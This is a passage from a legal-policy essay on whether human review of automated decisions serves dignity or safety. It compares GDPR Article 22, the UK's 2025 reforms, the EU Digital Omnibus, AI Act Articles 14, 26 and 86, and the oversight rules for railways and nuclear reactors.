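Regulators have also issued fines. The Italian regulator fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because it had not given its riders the safeguards in Article 22(3). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, attributes an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. Lazcoz and de Hert called the article an "unenforceable second-class right" in 2022, which now looks too pessimistic.

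The regulators' test concerns the human reviewer's power over the outcome. It does not require the reviewer to meet the person affected, or the process to be one that person would recognise as a hearing. An experienced fraud analyst who reads the whole file and changes one decision in five would pass easily, even if the drivers affected never learned her name.

### The United Kingdom replaces the ban

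The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaces Article 22 with four new articles. They came into force on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), which keeps the old safeguards for decisions taken before that date.

- **Article 22A** supplies definitions. A decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A significant decision is still one with legal or similarly significant effects.
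- **Article 22B** keeps a ban for sensitive data. An organisation can get round it with explicit consent. It can also do so if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A separate ban applies when the decision-maker relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for processing data.
- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for every significant, solely automated decision that uses personal data. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
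- **Article 22D** lets the government make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, and about the details of the safeguards. Parliament must approve them.

Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". For ordinary data, a company no longer needs a contract, a statute or consent before it automates a decision, though it still needs one of the GDPR's general legal grounds for using the data. This probably makes little difference to a bank that already relied on the contract exception, but it matters more to an employer that sifts job applications by software and could never show that this was necessary, or to a credit agency in SCHUFA's position.

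The reform improves some things. The same four safeguards apply whether a company relies on a contract, consent or its own legitimate interests, and the test of meaningful involvement is now in the statute. The *SCHUFA* ruling came too late to bind British courts, but the instruction to consider profiling could lead them to a similar result when an official merely endorses a score.

Article 22D is more troubling for dignity. Ministers could use it to set a demanding standard, or to declare that a brief glance at a screen counts as meaningful human involvement. A regulation can determine what satisfies the legal duty, but it cannot ensure that a person is heard or feels heard.

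The Act's rules for the police separate the dignity and safety rationales more sharply. They cover only adverse decisions and normally require the same safeguards as Article 22C. The police can withhold those safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A human still has to check whether the machine was wrong, but the suspect may never know that a machine singled him out. In that case he cannot put his side of the story, which is the part of human review that protects his dignity.

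The test is weaker still for the intelligence services. Their rules apply to "entirely automated" decisions, meaning those made without an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision therefore falls outside the rules if an analyst could have intervened, even if she was not paying attention. Baum and Laux would call her a switch, and perhaps not an overseer.

### The Digital Omnibus

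In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission said it wanted to simplify the rules while preserving the same standards of protection, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

The Commission's version of Article 22 no longer worded the rule as a right. It allowed a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to rest solely on automated processing only where one of the three existing exceptions applied. It added that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

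The first change is smaller than it looks, because "you may not do this unless A, B or C" and "you may do this only where A, B or C" permit exactly the same things. But it does change the starting point, which matters because courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and an applicant who can point to a right is in a stronger position than one who can only point out that a company has failed to meet a condition.

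The sentence about contracts could matter more. A human can take almost any decision about a loan or a phone contract, given enough time. If that means automation is never "necessary", the contract exception almost never applies, which the legislature can hardly have intended. So the Commission had an uncertainty to resolve. But if the availability of a human is irrelevant, the word "necessary" restricts very little, and a company can automate the decision simply because it prefers software.

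The Presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, circulated a revised text in February 2026, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The following month, the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise draft appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22's structure, and it welcomed the removal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

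By 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) had restored Article 22's "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, in different words. It kept the three exceptions and the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. However, the accompanying recital retained the Commission's point that, for contracts, the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". Where several equally effective automated solutions exist, the controller should choose the less intrusive one, but this test does not compare automated solutions with a human decision.

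People who wanted a bolder reform thought the changes were too weak. Truth on the Market complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that much of what remained of the Commission's GDPR reforms had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, which do not have the binding force of an article. In *Digital omnibus* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE had already described the original package as largely an administrative clean-up.

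AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the Presidency sought agreement on a negotiating mandate in late June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The May draft shows which way the member states were moving on Article 22, but they revised the package several times after that, so the mandate's wording may differ.

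By October the public argument had moved to other parts of the package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* highlights the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb attacked the mandate for making it too easy to use personal data "in the context of AI". Irish ministers, who led the talks, defended the package as a way to cut compliance costs while keeping standards high. When White wrote on 22 October, negotiations between the institutions could not begin because the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

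### What people lose when a ban becomes a permission

For most data, the British reform replaces a prior human decision with later human review, so it shows what is at stake more clearly than the European reform does. What people lose through this change depends on why they wanted a human to make the decision.

Replacing the ban with a permission is a large loss for someone who thinks that a machine's judgment is disrespectful in itself. Under the ban, an organisation had to involve a human or fit within an exception. Under the permission, a human gets involved only if she asks, and by then the machine has already judged her. She also loses the power to refuse, which she used to have when no contract or statute applied, because the organisation then needed her consent.

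Article 22C may be better than the old rule for people who care about having a voice. The old rule allowed a clerk they never met to decide from the file alone, whereas Article 22C lets them make representations and contest the outcome. But people have to use these rights themselves, so Huq's worry about who appeals applies to dignity as much as to accuracy. If everyone is entitled to a hearing, a rule that gives hearings mainly to people who are good at asking for them is a poor one.

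The effect on safety depends on how good the humans are. Take some invented numbers. A lender's software wrongly refuses 100 people. Under the ban, a hurried clerk has to approve each refusal, and she spots 10 of the mistakes. Under the permission, 30 of the 100 people ask for a review, and a careful reviewer puts 20 of their cases right. In general, later review rescues more wrongly refused people if

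*a* × *c* > *d*,

where *a* is the share of them who ask, *c* is the share of those cases that the reviewer corrects, and *d* is the share that a human would have caught beforehand. A diligent clerk who caught 40 of the 100 would reverse the result.

The formula makes later review look better than it is, for two reasons. First, applicants don't appeal against loans they should not have received, so later review almost never catches mistakes in their favour, while a clerk who sees every file might. Second, the formula gives a late correction the same value as an early one. That is reasonable when the decision is about a phone contract, but not when a family has lost its home while waiting for the review.

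Supporters of the reform can fairly answer that many prior human decisions never offered much protection. If staff approve whatever appears on the screen, a ban on full automation makes companies pay for signatures that protect nobody. Supporters might add that a company could spend the savings on reviewers. But it could also keep the money, and the British Act sets no rule on how many reviewers a company must employ or how long they should take.

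### Article 22 as an accountability procedure

Lazcoz and de Hert think both sides pay too much attention to the individual's right. They note that Article 22's predecessor was easy to circumvent and that courts and regulators rarely enforced it. In their view, an individual right can put a human in the process but reveals little about whether the human makes any difference. An applicant can ask for a person, but she cannot know how often, if ever, that person overturns a decision.

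They would treat human intervention as a procedure by which an organisation takes responsibility for its decisions and proves that it has done so. Article 5(2) of the GDPR already requires this in general terms by making organisations responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requiring them to demonstrate compliance. The main tool would be the data protection impact assessment, which organisations must carry out before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people.

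Under this approach, a bank would have to show before launch that human intervention could work. It would have to decide who will intervene, at what stage, and with what power to change the result. It would then collect evidence for as long as the system runs. If the evidence showed that the humans contributed nothing, the bank would have to stop listing them as a safeguard. Lazcoz and de Hert insist that human intervention "will not work without human governance", and do not regard it as a cure for everything that can go wrong.

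This procedure is a more promising way to find clerks who don't properly review decisions than waiting for an affected person to sue. A regulator who saw a record of 5,000 approvals and no refusals would learn a good deal that no single applicant could discover. Although the procedure's declared aim is accountability, in practice it would mostly serve the safety rationale, because it tests whether the human improves the system's decisions.

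Its weakness is that it pays too little attention to the applicant. The GDPR does not oblige companies to publish their impact assessments, so she may never see the evidence that her safeguard works. A bank with excellent paperwork could still refuse to listen to her. Lazcoz and de Hert recognise a second purpose in the Commission's preparatory work for the 1995 directive, letting people contest decisions about themselves, but they consider accountability more important. It seems a law could serve both purposes by keeping the right and also requiring organisations to prove that the person who answers the complaint has real influence.

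The Omnibus is also relevant to this proposal. The May draft would replace the national lists of processing that requires an impact assessment with a single EU list that the EDPB would draw up. If accountability is to partly replace Article 22, its effectiveness will depend heavily on which automated decisions are on that list.

### The seven questions

The table applies the seven questions to the EU's current Article 22 and to the new British articles for non-sensitive data.

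| Question | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A solely automated decision with a serious effect on a person | The same | Dignity |
| Who can enforce it? | The person, or a regulator acting without a complaint | The same | Both |
| When does the human act? | Before the decision, or on request afterwards if an exception applies | On request afterwards | Either |
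| What must the human be able to do? | Change the decision after considering the relevant data | Have "meaningful" involvement, which ministers may define | Safety |
| Can the person waive it? | Yes, by explicit consent | She can simply not ask | Dignity |
| Would a more accurate machine end it? | No | No | Dignity |
| What remedy follows a breach? | Orders, fines, and compensation for proven damage | Broadly the same | Safety |

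The remedies for a breach of Article 22 are the hardest part to reconcile with the view that it protects dignity. If a lender's software correctly refuses an applicant without anyone hearing her, and no exception applies, she can complain to the regulator, which can fine the lender or order it to change its practices. But the Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. She would have to prove not only that no human had judged her, but that this had caused her some damage.

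## Human oversight of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about people, whereas the AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mainly a law about products. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already cover, such as medical devices and lifts. Others perform sensitive tasks listed in Annex III, such as assessing students, sifting job applications, scoring borrowers or helping judges. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites the Commission's estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

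Annex III includes software that keeps a power grid safe and software that scores people's credit. The same article on human oversight therefore applies to both, although only the credit-scoring software judges people.

### What the provider builds and whom the deployer appoints

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The provider can build in safeguards or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk.

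The AI Act divides oversight duties between provider and deployer, much as product safety law usually divides duties between maker and user. The maker of a circular saw fits a guard and writes the manual, and the workshop trains its staff. But the maker of a saw has a good idea of what people will cut with it, whereas Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI provider chooses most of the oversight measures while knowing much less than the deployer about where the system will run. A firm might test its hiring software on a broad population and then sell it to an employer whose applicants are mostly recent immigrants. Providers must collect information after a system goes on sale, but nothing obliges provider and deployer to plan the oversight together before first use.

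Under Article 14(4), the provider must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
2. stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
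5. intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Overriding a system changes one result, while stopping it affects everything it is doing. The words "in a safe state" matter because switching a machine off can be dangerous. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, so a safe halt might mean freezing until someone unloads it. Loan software is easy to switch off, but applicants could then wait weeks for an answer unless the bank still has staff who can assess loans without it.

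*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to test this list. It assumes that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and argues that an overseer is effective only if she can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, is in control of her own actions, and wants to do the job properly. The abilities to understand and interpret give her knowledge, and the abilities to override and stop give her power. The list has almost nothing about motives, so a racist who supervises a university admissions system could have all five abilities and use the override to reject applicants of colour.

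The list in Article 14(4) also covers the system's output but not its input. A loan officer might interpret a score correctly and never learn that it was based on someone else's debts. Sterz and colleagues describe Article 14(4) as "a loose collection of items", and it does seem to have been drafted by several people, since it combines a stop button with a general duty to enable understanding.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the clause on automation bias is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The clause requires only that the overseer can remain aware of the bias. It binds the provider, even though the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier think a provider that only put a warning in the manual would not comply, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and they argue that deployers share the duty through Article 26.

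People can also trust machines too little, which the Act does not mention. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if that means some human error. If so, Article 14 is based partly on something other than safety. But there is also a safety reason to worry more about excessive trust, since a faulty system can repeat its mistake in thousands of cases, while an overseer who wrongly rejects a system's output affects only the cases she handles.

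### Fundamental rights as things that can go wrong

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights opens with human dignity, so one could read the reference to fundamental rights as making dignity a reason for oversight.

The dignity rationale does not explain Article 14(2) well. An overseer can reduce the risk of discrimination by noticing that hiring software keeps rejecting women and stopping it, but she cannot protect a supposed right to be judged by a person in this way. If being judged by a machine wrongs the applicant in itself, the wrong happens even when the machine works perfectly, so closer monitoring does not help. The overseer would have to make the decision herself, which Article 14 does not generally require. The safety rationale explains Article 14(2) better, provided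 that discrimination and similar wrongs count as harms. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not mention human autonomy as an aim of oversight either, although the EU's earlier ethics guidelines had linked autonomy to oversight.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match in remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned.

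The arithmetic of a second check is attractive. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts a fifth of false matches. If they make their mistakes independently, both will accept only 4 per cent. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph, after the same software has told them it is a match, will tend to make the same mistakes. If each accepts a share *p* of false matches, and the correlation between their mistakes is *r*, the share that both accept is

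*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, this comes to 12 per cent, three times the figure for independent checkers. The benefit of the rule therefore depends on how independent the checks are. Recital 73 sets a loose standard for this. One of the two checkers may be the person operating the system, and both may work for the same organisation. It can also be enough for the system's logs to record each verification automatically.

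Safety clearly explains this rule best, since one judge would be enough for a person who is owed a human judge.

The exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the law may treat the rule as disproportionate, is harder to defend because a false match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26 partly fills the gap for police who search recorded footage for a suspect. They generally need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the system's output. The word "solely" comes from data protection law and raises the same difficulty here as it does there, that a token human review might satisfy the requirement.

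### The right to an explanation

Article 86 looks more like a dignitary right than any other part of the Act. It lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as the power grid.

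AlgoSoc reports that the Commission's original proposal did not include the right to explanation, which negotiators added later. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) attributes this partly to campaigning by consumer groups.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, including those not based solely on it. It therefore extends to people whose cases a human decided with a machine's help, whom the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions did not clearly cover. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent right.

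The Article 86 right to an explanation belongs to the person affected, who does not have to show that anyone made a mistake. Both features fit a concern for dignity. BEUC stresses the more practical benefit that people who know the reasons for an unfair or erroneous decision can challenge it. But Article 86 does not say that a human must provide the explanation or that anyone must reconsider the decision, so a borrower could receive a very good automated explanation and have no one to reply to.

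### Judges

According to *Recital 61*, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals are not binding; the binding text classifies tools for judges as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that searches earlier judgments, finds patterns of legal reasoning in them and drafts passages for the final decision. The whole tool is high-risk, even if one of its functions would not be on its own, because its combined outputs may influence the result.

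The argument from role-reversibility, that those who judge should be open to judgment in the same way, fits the recital much better than the argument from safety. Safety does not explain the recital very well because catching an error requires some idea of the right answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier observe that nothing outside legal procedure can establish that a judgment is correct. The only test of one procedure's result is another procedure, such as an appeal. This can't be entirely true, since DNA evidence sometimes shows that a court convicted the wrong person.

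The recital also mentions judicial independence, which is a third reason for human oversight, separate from dignity and safety. A government that could quietly adjust the software could change verdicts across the country without persuading or replacing any judges.

### What the affected person cannot demand

Article 14 does not give people affected by a system the right to a human decision, to speak to the overseer, or to learn who the overseer is. Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system, but this duty does not require deployers to listen to them.

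An overseer may supervise a system well without considering any individual. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, gives the example of software that decides employees' pay rises, where the overseer checks only that the overall pattern stays within a defined level of parity. This could be a sensible way to catch discrimination, but it would not help an employee who got no rise because the software misclassified her sick leave as idleness.

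Corrêa and colleagues hope that oversight will also bring empathy into decisions. They describe a teacher who talks to a struggling student and discovers that he has been looking after his siblings. They accept that the Act only partly delivers what they want, and a school could give an overseer all five abilities in Article 14(4) without her ever having such a conversation. According to *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, the Act also does not directly address human review of administrative decisions before they reach a court. A claimant who wants an official to reconsider a decision has to rely on the GDPR or national law.

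### One credit score under both laws

Suppose a bank buys scoring software from a specialist firm. The software gives a low score to the applicant with two missed payments, and a loan officer, who makes the final decision, refuses the loan.

Under the AI Act, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The firm must give the officer a screen she can interpret, help her stay aware of the risk of relying too much on the score, and let her override it. The bank must choose an officer with suitable training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the applicant that it is using the system. Suppose both companies do everything the Act requires.

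Under the GDPR, the outcome depends on how far the officer relied on the score. She was free to approve applicants with low scores, but the bank's records show that she refused 196 of the last 200. After *SCHUFA*, a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, and a refusal rate of 98 per cent suggests that this lender does. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that meeting Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act does not rule out a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act regulates choices about design and staffing, whereas the Court of Justice looked at the whole process of granting a loan. The bank would therefore need one of Article 22's exceptions and the accompanying safeguards.

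The EU's data protection authorities suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR. It can do so only if the officer uses the freedom the AI Act gives her.

The two laws also differ over accuracy. If the software is excellent and all 196 applicants would have defaulted, the officer was right to follow it, and on the safety view nothing has gone wrong. Article 22 has no exception for accurate decisions. The better the software gets, the more often a sensible officer will agree with it, and the harder it will be for the bank to prove that she made the decisions. Even if she studied every file and reached her own conclusions, the refusal rate could be the same as if she had simply followed the software. Laux and Ruschemeier think it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

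A bank can also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR while its oversight falls short of what the AI Act requires. For example, a bank officer might interview every applicant and make up her own mind, but not know that the score is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country. Her decisions would involve enough human judgment to satisfy the GDPR, but she would lack the understanding of the system's limits that she is supposed to have under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

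The firm that designed the screen probably has no responsibility under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a company that only supplies a system usually has no influence over how the bank processes personal data, so it does not share the bank's GDPR duties. This is awkward if the screen's design led the officer to follow the score.

The applicant's rights depend on whether a court finds that the refusal was solely automated. If it was, the GDPR entitles her to an explanation and, where the bank relies on a contract or consent, to have a human hear her objection. If the officer really made the decision, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles her to an explanation but not to a second hearing. The new consumer credit rules may then help her, because their right to human intervention applies even if the refusal was not solely automated.

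### A gate and a switch at the same desk

According to Baum and Laux, Article 22 of the GDPR, on its natural reading, requires a "gate", a person without whom no decision can be made, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires a "switch", a person ready to step in. They conclude that Article 14, if implemented well, may protect people better than Article 22.

This is persuasive as a reading of the text, but a little unfair to Article 22 as it is now applied, because courts and regulators already refuse to count rubber-stamping as human involvement. It also measures protection by how much risk is reduced, but a vigilant engineer monitoring the whole system cannot replace an attentive loan officer for an applicant who wants someone to hear her out.

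In a small bank, the same officer may have to decide each loan application and also notice when the system, or her own use of it, is going wrong. Baum and Laux recommend that someone else review her decisions together, so that her habits are visible. They also worry about people who work closely with a system for a long time. A hospital doctor who supervises software that predicts which patients will deteriorate may gradually come to judge danger by the software's criteria, and the effect persists even when she overrides it. A loan officer who has used a system's scores for ten years may have the same trouble forming an independent view of a borrower.

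As one remedy, Sterz and colleagues discuss showing people the machine's output only after they have formed their own view. This could help the bank under both laws. The officer would be better able to spot a bad score, and a record of her first opinion would be evidence that she had a real part in the decision.

### How to tell whether oversight works

An inspector could test compliance with a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust the system too much. The bank in the example could satisfy every item even if its officer always followed the system's score.

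Alternatively, the bank could run an experiment, planting wrong scores among the real ones and counting how many the officer catches. If it plants 50 and she catches 30, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent. To narrow that range to five percentage points either side, the bank would need to plant nearly 370 errors and correct every one before it reached a customer. Langer and colleagues warn that such studies need specialist staff, that their results may not carry over to other settings, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them when the software or the staff change. The Act also doesn't specify what detection rate would be good enough.

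When overseers are tested with planted errors, there may be no agreement on what counts as a fairness error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system misses the threshold by less than one person. An overseer who lets this pass may be inattentive, or she may have made a reasonable judgment. EU discrimination law has mostly relied on context and judges' assessments rather than fixed ratios, and she would have to follow the law over the provider's formula.

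Automation bias is also hard to prove, because a single bad decision rarely shows it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps for signs of inattention. Refusals recorded three seconds apart would be fairly strong evidence. Langer and colleagues fear that without concrete standards almost any oversight arrangement could pass, particularly if companies may justify theirs afterwards.

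### Standards, guidance and dates

The Act leaves the detail to European technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply, but Sterz and colleagues point out that courts will still have to decide whether oversight was effective in a particular case. The standard on human oversight is not finished. The German standards body, DIN, published a draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may be less useful to a bank that buys AI software than to the firm that makes it.

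The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations until the standards are ready. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) address which systems count as high-risk, and their contents page lists a separate section on the role of human involvement. The guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

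Classification matters because of an exemption in Article 6(3). Some Annex III systems escape the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Providers judge this for themselves. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person may lean too heavily even on a system that is only meant to support her. The exemption is also circular, since a provider can cite human review to avoid the very rules that would make the review work. (It would not help the firm in the loan example, because a system that profiles people always remains high-risk.)

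None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed them. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, a delay of 16 months;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in the products that Annex I covers, a delay of 12 months.

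Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the legislators blamed late standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The agreed text also relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support such understanding but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Article 26 separately requires human overseers to be competent.

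Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that decide this have been postponed. It is therefore doubtful whether a refused borrower can use the right before December 2027.

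### Deliberate or confused?

There is good evidence that the legislators combined different aims on purpose. They added a right to explanation, Article 86, which the Commission had left out of its proposal, and placed it with the remedies rather than with the product requirements. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide an equivalent right, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. This looks like a division of labour in which the AI Act makes systems safer and the GDPR gives individuals legal claims.

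The argument that the Act confuses safety with the protection of rights is strongest for Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a mismatch between two legal traditions. Product safety law is based on the assumption that regulators can measure harm and set an acceptable level of risk. Fundamental rights law requires any interference with a particular person's rights to be proportionate, and aims to give that person the greatest possible protection. A provider can reasonably say that its brakes fail once in ten million uses, but it would be odd to say that its software violates the right to equal treatment at an acceptable rate. Article 14(2) covers both kinds of risk in one phrase and gives the overseer no guidance for when they conflict.

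The combination of laws seems deliberate, but the overseer's job seems poorly thought out. Article 14 is a safety rule that counts rights violations among the harms, which is reasonably coherent. Problems arise when a bank assumes that the person it appointed under Article 26 also supplies the human decision required by Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act could have prevented much of this confusion with one sentence stating that appointing an overseer does not by itself make a decision human.

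### The seven questions

| Question | Articles 14 and 26 | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | The system is high-risk, even if it judges nobody | Safety |
| Who can enforce it? | Public authorities; people can complain to them but cannot demand a human | Safety |
| When does the human act? | While the system is in use, and before anyone acts on a biometric match | Safety |
| What must the human be able to do? | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | Safety |
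| Can the person waive it? | No | Safety |
| Would a more accurate machine end it? | It could lighten the duty, but not end it while the system remains high-risk | Mostly safety |
| What remedy follows a breach? | Correcting or withdrawing the system, and fines | Safety |

Most of these questions have different answers for Article 86. A serious decision about a person triggers the right, and she can choose whether to invoke it. The right would still apply if the system became more accurate. A bank that refused her for good reasons but never explained them would be in breach, even if the explanation could not have changed the result.

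## Duties to monitor and stop machines when no one is being judged

Long before AI laws existed, American regulators had to decide what people need to run trains and nuclear reactors safely. These machines are not used to judge people, so the rules for them show what an oversight mandate looks like when safety is its only purpose.

### What the rules for trains and reactors specify

Positive Train Control is a system that stops a train automatically to prevent an accident. Crootof and colleagues describe the federal railway rules for such systems as they stood in 2022. Designers had to allow for the fact that a driver can take in only so much information, forgets things, and expects the same action to have the same result each time. The system had to warn her in good time before she needed to act, and show her what it had done automatically and why. It also had to keep her "in the loop" for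 at least thirty minutes at a time. (In these rules the phrase means that she stays mentally engaged. It does not mean that the train needs her consent to brake.)

The railway rules also covered screen layout. They called for urgent information in the centre of the driver's view, less urgent information in the bottom right corner, and no more than seven colours. Not all the design criteria were mandatory. Other provisions dealt with fatigue. Companies also had to keep a log of hazards and record their assumptions about human performance, so that someone could later compare them with what happened on the railway. A bank would learn a lot if it had to record how many faulty credit scores it expected its loan officer to catch, and then check.

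Reactor control rooms got similar attention after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light on the panel went out when the controls signalled a relief valve to close, and the operators thought the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. The newest American reactor rules, Part 53, require a direct indication of whether such valves are open or closed, according to eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. Companies can use Part 53 instead of the older licensing rules, and its effective date is 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026).

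Under Part 53, a company that wants to operate a reactor must explain how it will divide the safety functions among people, automation and the physical design of the plant. It also needs a staffing plan. Part 53 doesn't set one number of operators for every plant, so the company proposes its own. If safety depends on the operators, the plan must use human-factors analysis to show that their numbers, positions and qualifications are sufficient. Each shift must be able to call on someone who knows the plant and has an engineering licence or a relevant degree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve both the staffing plan and the training programmes.

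The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allow only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls and bar whoever supervises fuel loading from having other duties at the time. The federal rules on individual licences, also in the eCFR, address fading skills by requiring operators at power reactors to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job.

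AI laws contain few rules this specific. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require competent overseers with suitable tools, but they do not limit how many systems one person may watch or how long she may watch them without a break, or require her to practise taking over from them.

Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. A driver's cab has one purpose, whereas the AI Act covers both lifts and exam marking, and a limit of seven colours would not suit everything it covers. Crootof and colleagues also caution that their examples are from industries where failures often kill or injure people, which helps to justify heavy and costly regulation. The NRC's older rule was itself brief. It required a control room that reflected "state-of-the-art human factor principles" and left the details to other documents, including 563 pages of design guidelines. Perhaps the bigger difference is that a reactor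 company has to persuade the NRC that its staffing will work, while a bank can appoint an AI overseer without anyone's approval.

### What is left for dignity

Crootof and colleagues call dignity less important, "though nonnegligible", where a decision does not affect anyone's dignity. Some concerns might remain, for example, when a power company has to cut off one district to save the rest of the grid. Its residents may reasonably ask why their district is always chosen, and someone who depends on a ventilator at home has a strong claim to be heard about the order of priority. But she needs that hearing when the company draws up its list, months in advance, because an engineer who stopped to listen to her during the emergency would be putting everyone else at risk.

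When no one is being judged, the dignitary rationale gives almost no reason to keep a person at the controls, and a regulator who thinks the person makes things worse is free to remove her.

### When safety means removing the human

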